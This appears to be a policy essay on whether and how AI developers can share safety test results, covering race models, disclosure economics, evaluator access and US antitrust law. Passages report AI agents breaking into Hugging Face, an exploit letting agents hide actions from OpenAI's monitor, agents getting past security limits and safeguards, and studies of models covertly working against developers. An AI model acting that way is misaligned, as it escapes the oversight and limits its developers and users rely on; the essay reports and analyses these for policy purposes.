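The most serious theoretical objection to sharing comes from models of technology races. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger tends to rise as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, and even about their own.

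A version with two companies shows why. Each company has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The company with the higher value of ability minus s wins the race, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. A company gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e measures hostility between the companies. At e = 0, a company does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a safe victory for its rival is as bad as a disaster.

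Suppose the leader is ahead in ability by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d, and can then expect a payoff of about s − d. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is the better choice when

s − d > (1 − e) × s, so s > d / e

The leader can therefore keep its position only by cutting its safety level to d / e, its lead divided by the level of hostility. With hostility of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it cuts safety to 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5, it can be completely safe and still win. If the companies did not know how close they were, neither could calculate how much safety it had to give up.

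*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that compete to adopt a dangerous military technology. It finds that states may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but harder if they learn that they are close, as in the example above. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

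Hostility between rivals also affects whether the one behind takes risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. This restraint can break down when the rivals are very hostile and the state behind is capable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result for individuals, with falling behind driving the unsafe choices when people chose between safe and unsafe development. A company that reads its partner's test results may learn that it has fallen behind.

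### Do those assumptions hold among partners?

The race models rely mainly on the assumptions that there is one prize, that the parties care a great deal about who gets it, and that a party can improve its chances by being less careful. Companies launching one service together fit these assumptions badly. A, B and C have the same launch date and will sell the same product, so none of them can beat the others at launch by cutting its own tests. If the service causes serious harm, it will damage all three companies' reputations.

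The assumptions fit better after the launch, because A, B and C will still compete with their next models. B may learn more about A's progress from A's network tests than from the published product, and could respond by rushing its own next release. The risk is also higher if any partner can leave and launch alone, or if the three are racing against a fourth company. Evidence that the fourth company is close behind could make all three less willing to take a bad test result seriously.

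The kind of information shared also matters. In the race models, the danger comes from knowing how capable a rival is. Knowing how careful a rival is has a different effect. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that companies are more likely to develop AI responsibly when they trust one another to do the same. They name four other conditions that help: large gains if everyone cooperates, large losses if nobody does, little to lose by cooperating when a partner doesn't, and little to gain from exploiting a partner who cooperates.

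Sharing results can lead a company to test thoroughly if its only reason for cutting corners is doubt about its partner. Suppose companies A and B each get a payoff of 4 if both test thoroughly and 1 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let q be the probability A assigns to B testing thoroughly. A's expected payoff is 4q from testing thoroughly and 3q + (1 − q) from cutting corners, so testing thoroughly is better when q is above one half. If q is 40%, A will cut corners, but if B's results raise q to 70%, A will test thoroughly. If the payoff for cutting corners while the other company tests thoroughly were 5 instead of 3, A would do better to cut corners whatever it believed about B, so B's results would not change its choice.

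Companies launching together are probably closer to the first version, because a careless test would harm all of them. The second version is more likely if a company can save a lot of money on testing, or move its best staff to its own next model, while its partners keep the service safe. An agreement that commits every company to a minimum amount of testing would reduce that temptation.

Secrecy can also make a race worse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that agree to slow down, and assumes that rivals can see a firm's progress only after it deploys a model. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before anyone reacts, and the more attractive it becomes to break the agreement. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, the danger comes from capabilities that rivals can see. The results differ because the firms in the 2026 model already have an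 agreement to protect and can respond when they see a partner breaking it. A joint launch with a signed contract is more like the 2026 model.

Sharing can also weaken the evidence. If C sees clean results from A and B before it has finished its own tests, it may stop testing early. With two independent tests instead of three, the companies would release a flawed system in 1.6% of cases instead of 0.64%. C might also copy a partner's methods and miss whatever that partner missed. The companies can avoid both problems if each completes its tests and records its results before they share any.

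## What do developers risk by sharing, and how can their secrets be protected?

A developer that shows a partner its evaluation results can lose commercial secrets, legal protection and its reputation, and may expose its weaknesses to attackers. Contracts, intermediaries and technical devices can reduce these dangers. Most do so by withholding part of the evidence, sometimes the part a partner needs to judge the risk.

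### What a developer can lose

Test results can reveal how a company trained its model, most clearly when they include the private reasoning that some models write out before they answer. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid this text from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival could train its own model on this text. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) nevertheless describes giving several outside testers direct access to the reasoning, because some deception may not show up anywhere else. A competitor could also learn from an unreleased model's results how far ahead its owner is. The sample contract terms that OpenAI published with that post therefore treat everything a tester produces with a non-public model as OpenAI's confidential information.

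A company can also lose its trade secrets through careless disclosure. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a company loses its property right in a secret by disclosing it to people who have no obligation to keep it. If A emailed its network test procedure to B and C before they signed a confidentiality agreement, A might have no claim against B for copying the procedure. Time limits are a less obvious risk. Under OpenAI's sample terms, the duty to keep ordinary information confidential ends two years after disclosure, while the duty to protect a trade secret lasts as long as the secret does. A partner could wait two years and argue that a set of test results was never a trade secret.

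Evidence can also end up in court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If a partner holds a copy of an incident report, a plaintiff can request it from the partner as well as from the developer. A confidentiality agreement doesn't prevent this. OpenAI's sample terms let a recipient hand over what a court demands, as long as the recipient tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Staying silent is also legally risky, because if the agent service harmed someone, a court might ask why A knew of a danger and did not tell C.

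Some results would help attackers. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, reviewed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security limits. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Flaws like these are a good reason for assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish, a principle reported in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

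Outsiders who test a model with lowered safeguards can also cause harm by accident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond a test's intended boundaries.

Developers also fear for their reputations. When Bowman and colleagues published the weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's models, the exercise embarrassed both developers, whereas a leak by one partner would embarrass only the other. Fear of bad publicity can also affect what outsiders write. Reuters reported in October 2026 that METR and Redwood had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. The two groups said this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face break-in.

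### When partners read silence as bad news

These losses give developers reasons to keep quiet, but there is a classic economic argument against doing so. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality will reveal it, because buyers will otherwise assume the worst.

Suppose that A's partners care about a safety score between 0 and 100, that all scores are equally likely, and that A can either prove its score or say nothing. If partners assumed that silent companies scored 50 on average, every company with a higher score would reveal it. Only companies below 50 would stay silent, so partners would lower their estimate to 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would gain by revealing their scores, and the estimate would fall to 12.5. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by revealing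 it.

The argument assumes that disclosure is free. Suppose instead that revealing a result exposes secrets worth 10 points to the company. Let t be the score at which a company does equally well by revealing it or staying silent. Silent companies score between 0 and t, so partners credit them with t/2, and

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Companies with scores below 20 stay silent. If the secrets are worth 40 points, companies with scores up to 80 stay silent, and partners can no longer tell whether a silent company has a bad result or is withholding a good one to protect its secrets.

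The argument also assumes that everyone knows A has a result. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped this assumption in 1985. Let q be the probability that A ran the test. A silent company then either has no result, in which case partners expect 50, or has a result below t, which averages t/2. The threshold is the score partners expect from silence:

t = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (t/100)]

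which gives

t = 100 × [√(1 − q) − (1 − q)] / q

If partners are 75% sure that a company ran the test, it can hide a score in the bottom third, below about 33 out of 100, by passing for a company that never ran the test. Even if they are 99% sure, it can still hide a score below 9.

If partners cannot check a score, the argument fails altogether. A company with a score of 5 can claim 95, so nobody learns anything from any claim.

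Real partners face both difficulties. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but according to Reuters they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They noticed the gaps because they were specialists who had spent days with the material. B and C, reading a folder of files from A, would be much less likely to notice such gaps.

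As an easy first step, A, B and C could enter every test in a shared register before running it. If a result was missing, the other companies could see that and ask why. The register would reveal what each company thought worth testing, but none of the scores.

### Confidentiality agreements

A purpose-limited confidentiality agreement lets the recipient see the evidence but restricts how they may use it. Under OpenAI's sample terms, an outside tester may use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI and needs written approval before publishing. The contract's terms are also confidential.

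This protection harms the quality of a joint decision least, because the recipient can see everything, including raw transcripts. However, the developer has to trust everyone who reads the material. That trust may be reasonable when the reader works for a tester that sells no models. An engineer at a rival, though, cannot forget what the documents revealed about training, and may make better choices on the next model without copying anything. The developer would also struggle to prove a breach. OpenAI's terms exempt information that the recipient's staff developed without access to the secret, so B could say that a different team had reached the same idea.

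The agreement also has to name the joint launch decision as a permitted use, which the Frontier Model Forum's list of purposes does not.

### Clean teams

Merging companies have a similar problem, because they remain competitors until the deal closes and competition law limits what they may share. They often set up a clean team, a small, separate group of outside lawyers, consultants and sometimes a few employees who have no part in sales or pricing. The team studies both companies' confidential data and passes on only agreed conclusions, such as how much the merged company could save on purchasing.

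A, B and C could each lend a test specialist to such a team. The team would see both A's network results and C's method for bypassing the safeguards. It could tell all three companies to postpone the launch until C had fixed the problem, without revealing anything to B's managers about how A tests its models.

The companies would have to trust the team's members and accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it. Safety findings would also be harder to summarise than purchasing costs. C's engineers cannot repair a safeguard unless someone explains how the agent got past it, so the team would have to pass on some sensitive details. Few people can interpret such results well, and many of them also build models. If a team member returned to that work a week later, the wall would no longer protect the companies' secrets. A waiting period reduces this risk, and OpenAI's *Our first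 phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols for outside assessors.

### Testing without keeping the data

A developer can keep its model on its own computers and let a partner send it questions. Under zero data retention, the developer deletes the questions and the model's answers after replying. OpenAI says it has offered this to outside testers when they needed it.

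Keeping test questions private mostly protects the tester. A group that tests models with questions about making pathogens doesn't want copies on another company's servers, and a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to pass the test. *Position* (2025), a paper on the outside evaluation of proprietary AI systems, argues that good evaluation requires privacy for both the model's owner and the evaluator.

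The developer reveals only how the model behaves, although a rival that recorded enough answers could train an imitation on them. The tester has to trust that the developer deletes the questions and that the model answering them is the version the companies will launch. The developer has to trust the tester too, because deletion removes the log it would use to notice a tester misusing a model with lowered safeguards. After the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in August, some developers may not accept losing that log.

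### Proving that a company ran a test

Secure computing could remove some of this need for trust. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot see or change what happens inside. The developer loads its encrypted weights, and the partner loads its encrypted test. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that gives the score and identifies the software, weights and questions by their digital fingerprints. The partner could learn the model's score without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the questions.

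Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that the method can work for question-and-answer tests. But anyone can download Llama 3.1, so the trial did not show whether a company would trust the method with weights it wanted to keep secret.

Zero-knowledge proofs protect a model's weights with mathematics instead of special chips. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and computes a proof that a model with those weights produced the answers. A partner can check the proof without seeing the weights. South and colleagues demonstrated this on a sample of real models in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (2024). Computing the proof takes far more computation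 than running the model, so the method is poorly suited to long agent tests on the largest models.

Partners who use a sealed chip have to trust its manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips. With either method, A could run 20 versions of a test and prove only the best result, unless the companies had registered the test in advance. A could also pass with one model and launch another, unless someone compared the two models' fingerprints. Neither method can show that a test was worth running or explain B's strange runs, so a person still has to read those runs.

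### A verdict from an outside evaluator

A, B and C could instead give their evidence to an outside evaluator and receive a verdict. Each company would reveal its secrets only to the evaluator, which does not sell models and could combine the three sets of findings.

An evaluator may run its own tests or check the developer's work. OpenAI had outside reviewers check its work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in 2025. It tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous, an experiment that few outsiders have the resources to repeat. Over several weeks, it shared its methods and transcripts with the reviewers and changed the experiment on their advice. OpenAI says it recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. A partner could ask for such a record instead of the transcripts.

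A verdict can be wrong because the tests don't match real use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to several agents or a whole system like the one A, B and C are launching.

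The evaluator may also have too much to read. METR and Redwood had so much material on the Hugging Face break-in that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

An evaluator's financial ties to a developer are another concern. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with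 the companies they assess. Partners choosing an evaluator for a joint launch could ask whether it earns more from one of them than from the others.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 5 October, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. Reuters reported that the companies feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides had discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring the evaluators from working at two developers at once.

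Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already moved on by 8 October.

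Anthropic concedes the point for newcomers in its reply, including any evaluator a joint venture might bring in for the first time. OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the sample contracts it published in 2025, which required evaluators to submit publications for written approval. METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions when they published their monitoring review on 22 October. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received the full 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future, so OpenAI may have changed its practice since agreeing to that review.

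### The terms of November 2026

OpenAI's agreements with its four outside assessors, announced on 16 November, differ considerably. The table draws on the announcements, including long passages quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; six people for four months | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
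| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and many transcripts; six weeks | No publication of results on internal-only models |
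| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's and Transluce's agreements both let the developer remove confidential material and let the evaluator tell readers that something is missing. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI agreed not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may also remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

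Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. These terms restore part of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, because readers can see the refusal. But OpenAI may have a legitimate secret to protect, so a refusal is only weak evidence of bad news. Readers also can't tell whether the missing evidence would have changed the conclusion.

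Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A, B and C could copy this arrangement, but they would have to send the unredacted findings to someone all three trusted rather than to a committee of the developer under review. They would also have to drop the restriction on internal-only models, since a partner needs the results before a model is public.

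Many critics focused on the assessors' access to people. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

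OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, employees who have seen the dismissals will probably be cautious with a partner's engineers, so A, B and C would need to give their staff written rules on what they may discuss.

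### What rivals and evaluators both want to see

By early December, Apollo was publicly complaining about its agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

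Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he said that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, as well as to transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. That run uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet judge how restrictive the limits are.

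The dispute concerns some of the hardest evidence to share. To find out whether training rewarded deception, Apollo needs to see the rewards, the training data and versions of the model saved along the way. A competitor would want the same material to copy OpenAI's methods. A person familiar with earlier dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Commercially valuable facts are often the ones needed to judge risk, so a rule that withholds all of them will withhold much of the safety evidence.

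Safety findings only partly overlap with trade secrets. Developer A can tell developer C that the agent breaks into networks more easily than anyone expected without explaining how it trained the planning model. C can tell A how the agent got past the safeguards, which would be useful to an attacker but would do little to help A build its next model.

B's unexplained runs are the difficult case because an investigator may need B's transcripts and training records to find the cause, and those are what B would least like a competitor to see. B could show them to an outside evaluator instead, as long as the evaluator was free to examine other parts of the training as needed.

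## Does competition law allow rivals to share results and decide together?

Under US law, competitors can probably share technical findings about the dangers of their models if they leave out prices and business plans. Agreeing to hold back products they would otherwise sell in competition is much riskier legally. The hypothetical developers A, B and C fall between these two cases, because they would share findings and then decide together when to launch an agent service that they jointly own. No court has yet ruled on such an arrangement between AI developers, so their lawyers would have to reason from cases in other fields, about engineers, petrol and car exhausts.

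### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would forbid most contracts. For example, a company that promises its output to one customer cannot sell it to another. Courts identify unreasonable restraints in two ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

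Courts condemn some agreements outright ("per se"), without asking what effects they had or why the companies made them. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and agreeing to limit output. Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, usually by showing that the companies have enough market power to do so. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

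The method a court chooses often decides the case. Customers and competitors who win a lawsuit recover three times their losses. In criminal cases, which the government mostly reserves for outright cartels, a company faces fines of up to $100 million and its managers up to ten years in prison.

Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. In 1990, the Court condemned a boycott by lawyers for poor defendants who had refused new cases until their fees went up, even though higher fees might have improved their clients' representation.

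A, B and C therefore could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition makes AI dangerous. They could argue that testing together gives customers a safer service, since product quality is an ordinary benefit of competition. It is less clear whether a court would count benefits to people who aren't customers. If a delay kept the agent from breaking into a hospital that had never bought the service, the hospital would benefit without being a customer in the market the court is examining.

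### Exchanging safety findings

Suppose A tells C the agent can do unexpected damage inside a network, and C tells A how it got past the safeguards. The nearest official guidance on this kind of exchange is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, issued in April 2014. They said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, they had in mind technical material, such as attack signatures and defences. They distinguished it from competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs, output and strategic plans, which could reduce competition if rivals exchanged it.

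C's jailbreak fits this description well. A's finding fits less well because it is a capability result, which describes a competitor's product rather than an attacker, as an attack signature does. Mondaq puts discussions of model capabilities closer to the legal limit for this reason. A partner that sees an unreleased model's full scores can work out how hard it needs to compete, which may harm customers even if nobody discusses prices.

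The Justice Department has also become less tolerant of information exchange, and has sued to stop exchanges between competitors (Mekki, 2026, *Fordham Law Review*). In 2023, for example, it sued Agri Stats, a company that circulated detailed figures on prices, costs and output among meat processors. Jailbreaks and test transcripts are very different from those figures, so the suit points to a risk in sharing commercial data alongside safety results, rather than in sharing the results themselves.

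### Exchanging release plans

While discussing test results, an engineer at B might mention that B's next model will come out in March. A could then hurry its own release, or slow down and spend less because it has no rival until March. In either case, A would no longer be making the independent decision that the Sherman Act is meant to protect. If A and B then both delayed their models, a plaintiff could point to the conversation and ask a jury to infer an agreement, although neither company had promised anything.

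The launch date of the joint service is different, because the three companies must agree on it to launch together. But it can be hard to keep that date separate from each company's own release dates. B might argue in its risk analysis that its model is acceptable because only vetted customers will have it until the summer, which also reveals its release plan. A clean team or an outside lawyer could rewrite the passage to say that B assumes only vetted customers will have the model during the first stage, without saying when that stage ends.

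### Agreeing to delay or withhold a product

If all three companies postpone the joint service until C has repaired its safeguards, they are making a decision about their own product. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), the Supreme Court considered a joint venture between Texaco and Shell that refined petrol and sold it under both brands in the western United States, charging the same price for both. The Court held that this was not automatically illegal, because the venture was pricing its own goods, as any company does. A court would probably treat the launch date of a joint service in the same way.

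The comparison is imperfect because Texaco and Shell no longer competed with each other in that market, whereas A, B and C will keep selling their own models. The partners might ask one another to promise not to launch a similar service alone while the joint one was on hold. Courts can accept such a promise if the venture reasonably needs it. A short-term promise that stopped A from using C's findings to launch first with someone else might qualify, but a promise by all three to hold back every new model almost certainly would not.

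This last promise would be an agreement between competitors to limit output, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument could make it legal if a court saw no other purpose in it. The firm thinks companies that agree to slow development together face much more legal risk than companies that fund safety research together and set their own timetables. A company can also slow down on its own, since Section 1 applies only to agreements.

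Enforcers have reason to be suspicious of such cooperation. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had presented their cooperation as joint research on a public problem. They settled that year without admitting the charge. Rivals who agree on when to release a technology can also agree to delay a costly safeguard, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which they have done.

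Common standards carry a similar risk when members use them against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to give the company antitrust immunity. *The "Safety" Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, raises this concern about AI, noting that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it. It adds that courts look at the effects of such standards, so a plaintiff need not prove that the safety motive was false.

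### The guidance that is missing and the protection that remains

In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines included safety zones, such as one for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, which the agencies would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies said the guidelines had fallen behind the case law, relied partly on withdrawn policies and outdated methods, and did not deal with new technologies such as AI.

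The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May. According to aicentral, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had criticised the withdrawal, saying it left millions of businesses "in the dark". The International Center for Law & Economics suggested a new threshold of 25% for joint research. The agencies have not announced a replacement, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still asking for guidance.

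The leading AI developers may not have lost much protection. The old safety zones never covered agreements that courts condemn outright, and three large developers together would probably have exceeded the 20% market share limit. But the leading developers did lose official guidance on how to separate the lawful parts of a collaboration from the rest.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act still applies. It requires courts to judge a joint research or production venture by the rule of reason. If the members notify both agencies, successful plaintiffs recover only their actual losses, not three times that amount. Joint testing by A, B and C could well qualify. But the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes exchanges of sales and marketing information that the venture does not need, and most agreements that restrict how members market or provide their own products. Holland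 & Knight calls the protection "only partial", and it largely leaves out the joint release decision.

A, B and C could also ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter. They would describe their plan, and the department would state whether it currently intended to challenge it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In July 2020, it told six drug makers that it would not challenge their plan to share information about their capacity to make antibody treatments, but not about prices. This precedent is encouraging for a safety exchange because capacity is normally sensitive information. However, a letter does not bind the department permanently or prevent customers, competitors or state attorneys general from suing. The department also normally publishes the request, which would make the project public.

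The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would extend it through 2035. A separate AI bill, the Great American AI Act, would also renew it, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

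### Do developers need an exemption?

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers.

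OpenAI took a different position that month on its own talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety. The talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not an agreement to slow or stop development. Lehane and Amodei can both be right because they were describing different acts.

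"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said on 15 September, as quoted by Mondaq. He meant that large companies could keep smaller competitors out through costly rules and permission to coordinate. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. He mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

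Two former enforcers also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous or unvetted products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division in the same years, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. His argument is strong for vulnerability reports, but it helps less when a company believes it can delay deployment only if its rivals do too.

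The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about this question. Most of those it quotes opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as prompt business-review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies may not be allowed to trade competition for safety, and that accepting one such trade would invite many others. The same expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Only one expert quoted was open to a formal exemption.

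The best argument for an exemption is that it could protect companies from private lawsuits. Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive, but only Congress can stop a competitor or customer from seeking triple damages. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a safety agreement that the Justice Department would tolerate. Even so, rivals have cooperated a good deal without an exemption, including through the Frontier Model Forum exchange and the 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic.

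### The Schiff and Banks proposal

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a limited exemption from competition law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the restriction.

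The listed risks include theft by a hostile state, help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of control over critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight or improves itself dangerously. The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk. Only an insubstantial part of their action could serve any other aim. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they met these conditions. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of it.

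The Justice Department would not have to approve a delay in advance, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop one by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall. A delay might do so, for example, if it kept a useful tool from people who defend computer networks. Because the notices would be exempt from public disclosure, customers and excluded competitors might never learn of an agreement that affected them, which would make their right to sue less useful.

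A's finding about network attacks would probably count as a listed risk, and B's unexplained runs might count if they suggested that the agent was evading oversight. The "exclusive purpose" test is the bigger obstacle, because A, B and C would be exchanging results partly to launch a commercial product, and a plaintiff could argue that this aim was more than insubstantial. They would be safer if they kept the exchange of findings separate from any business discussions. The bill would also do little to protect exchanges about ordinary product harms, such as bad medical advice.

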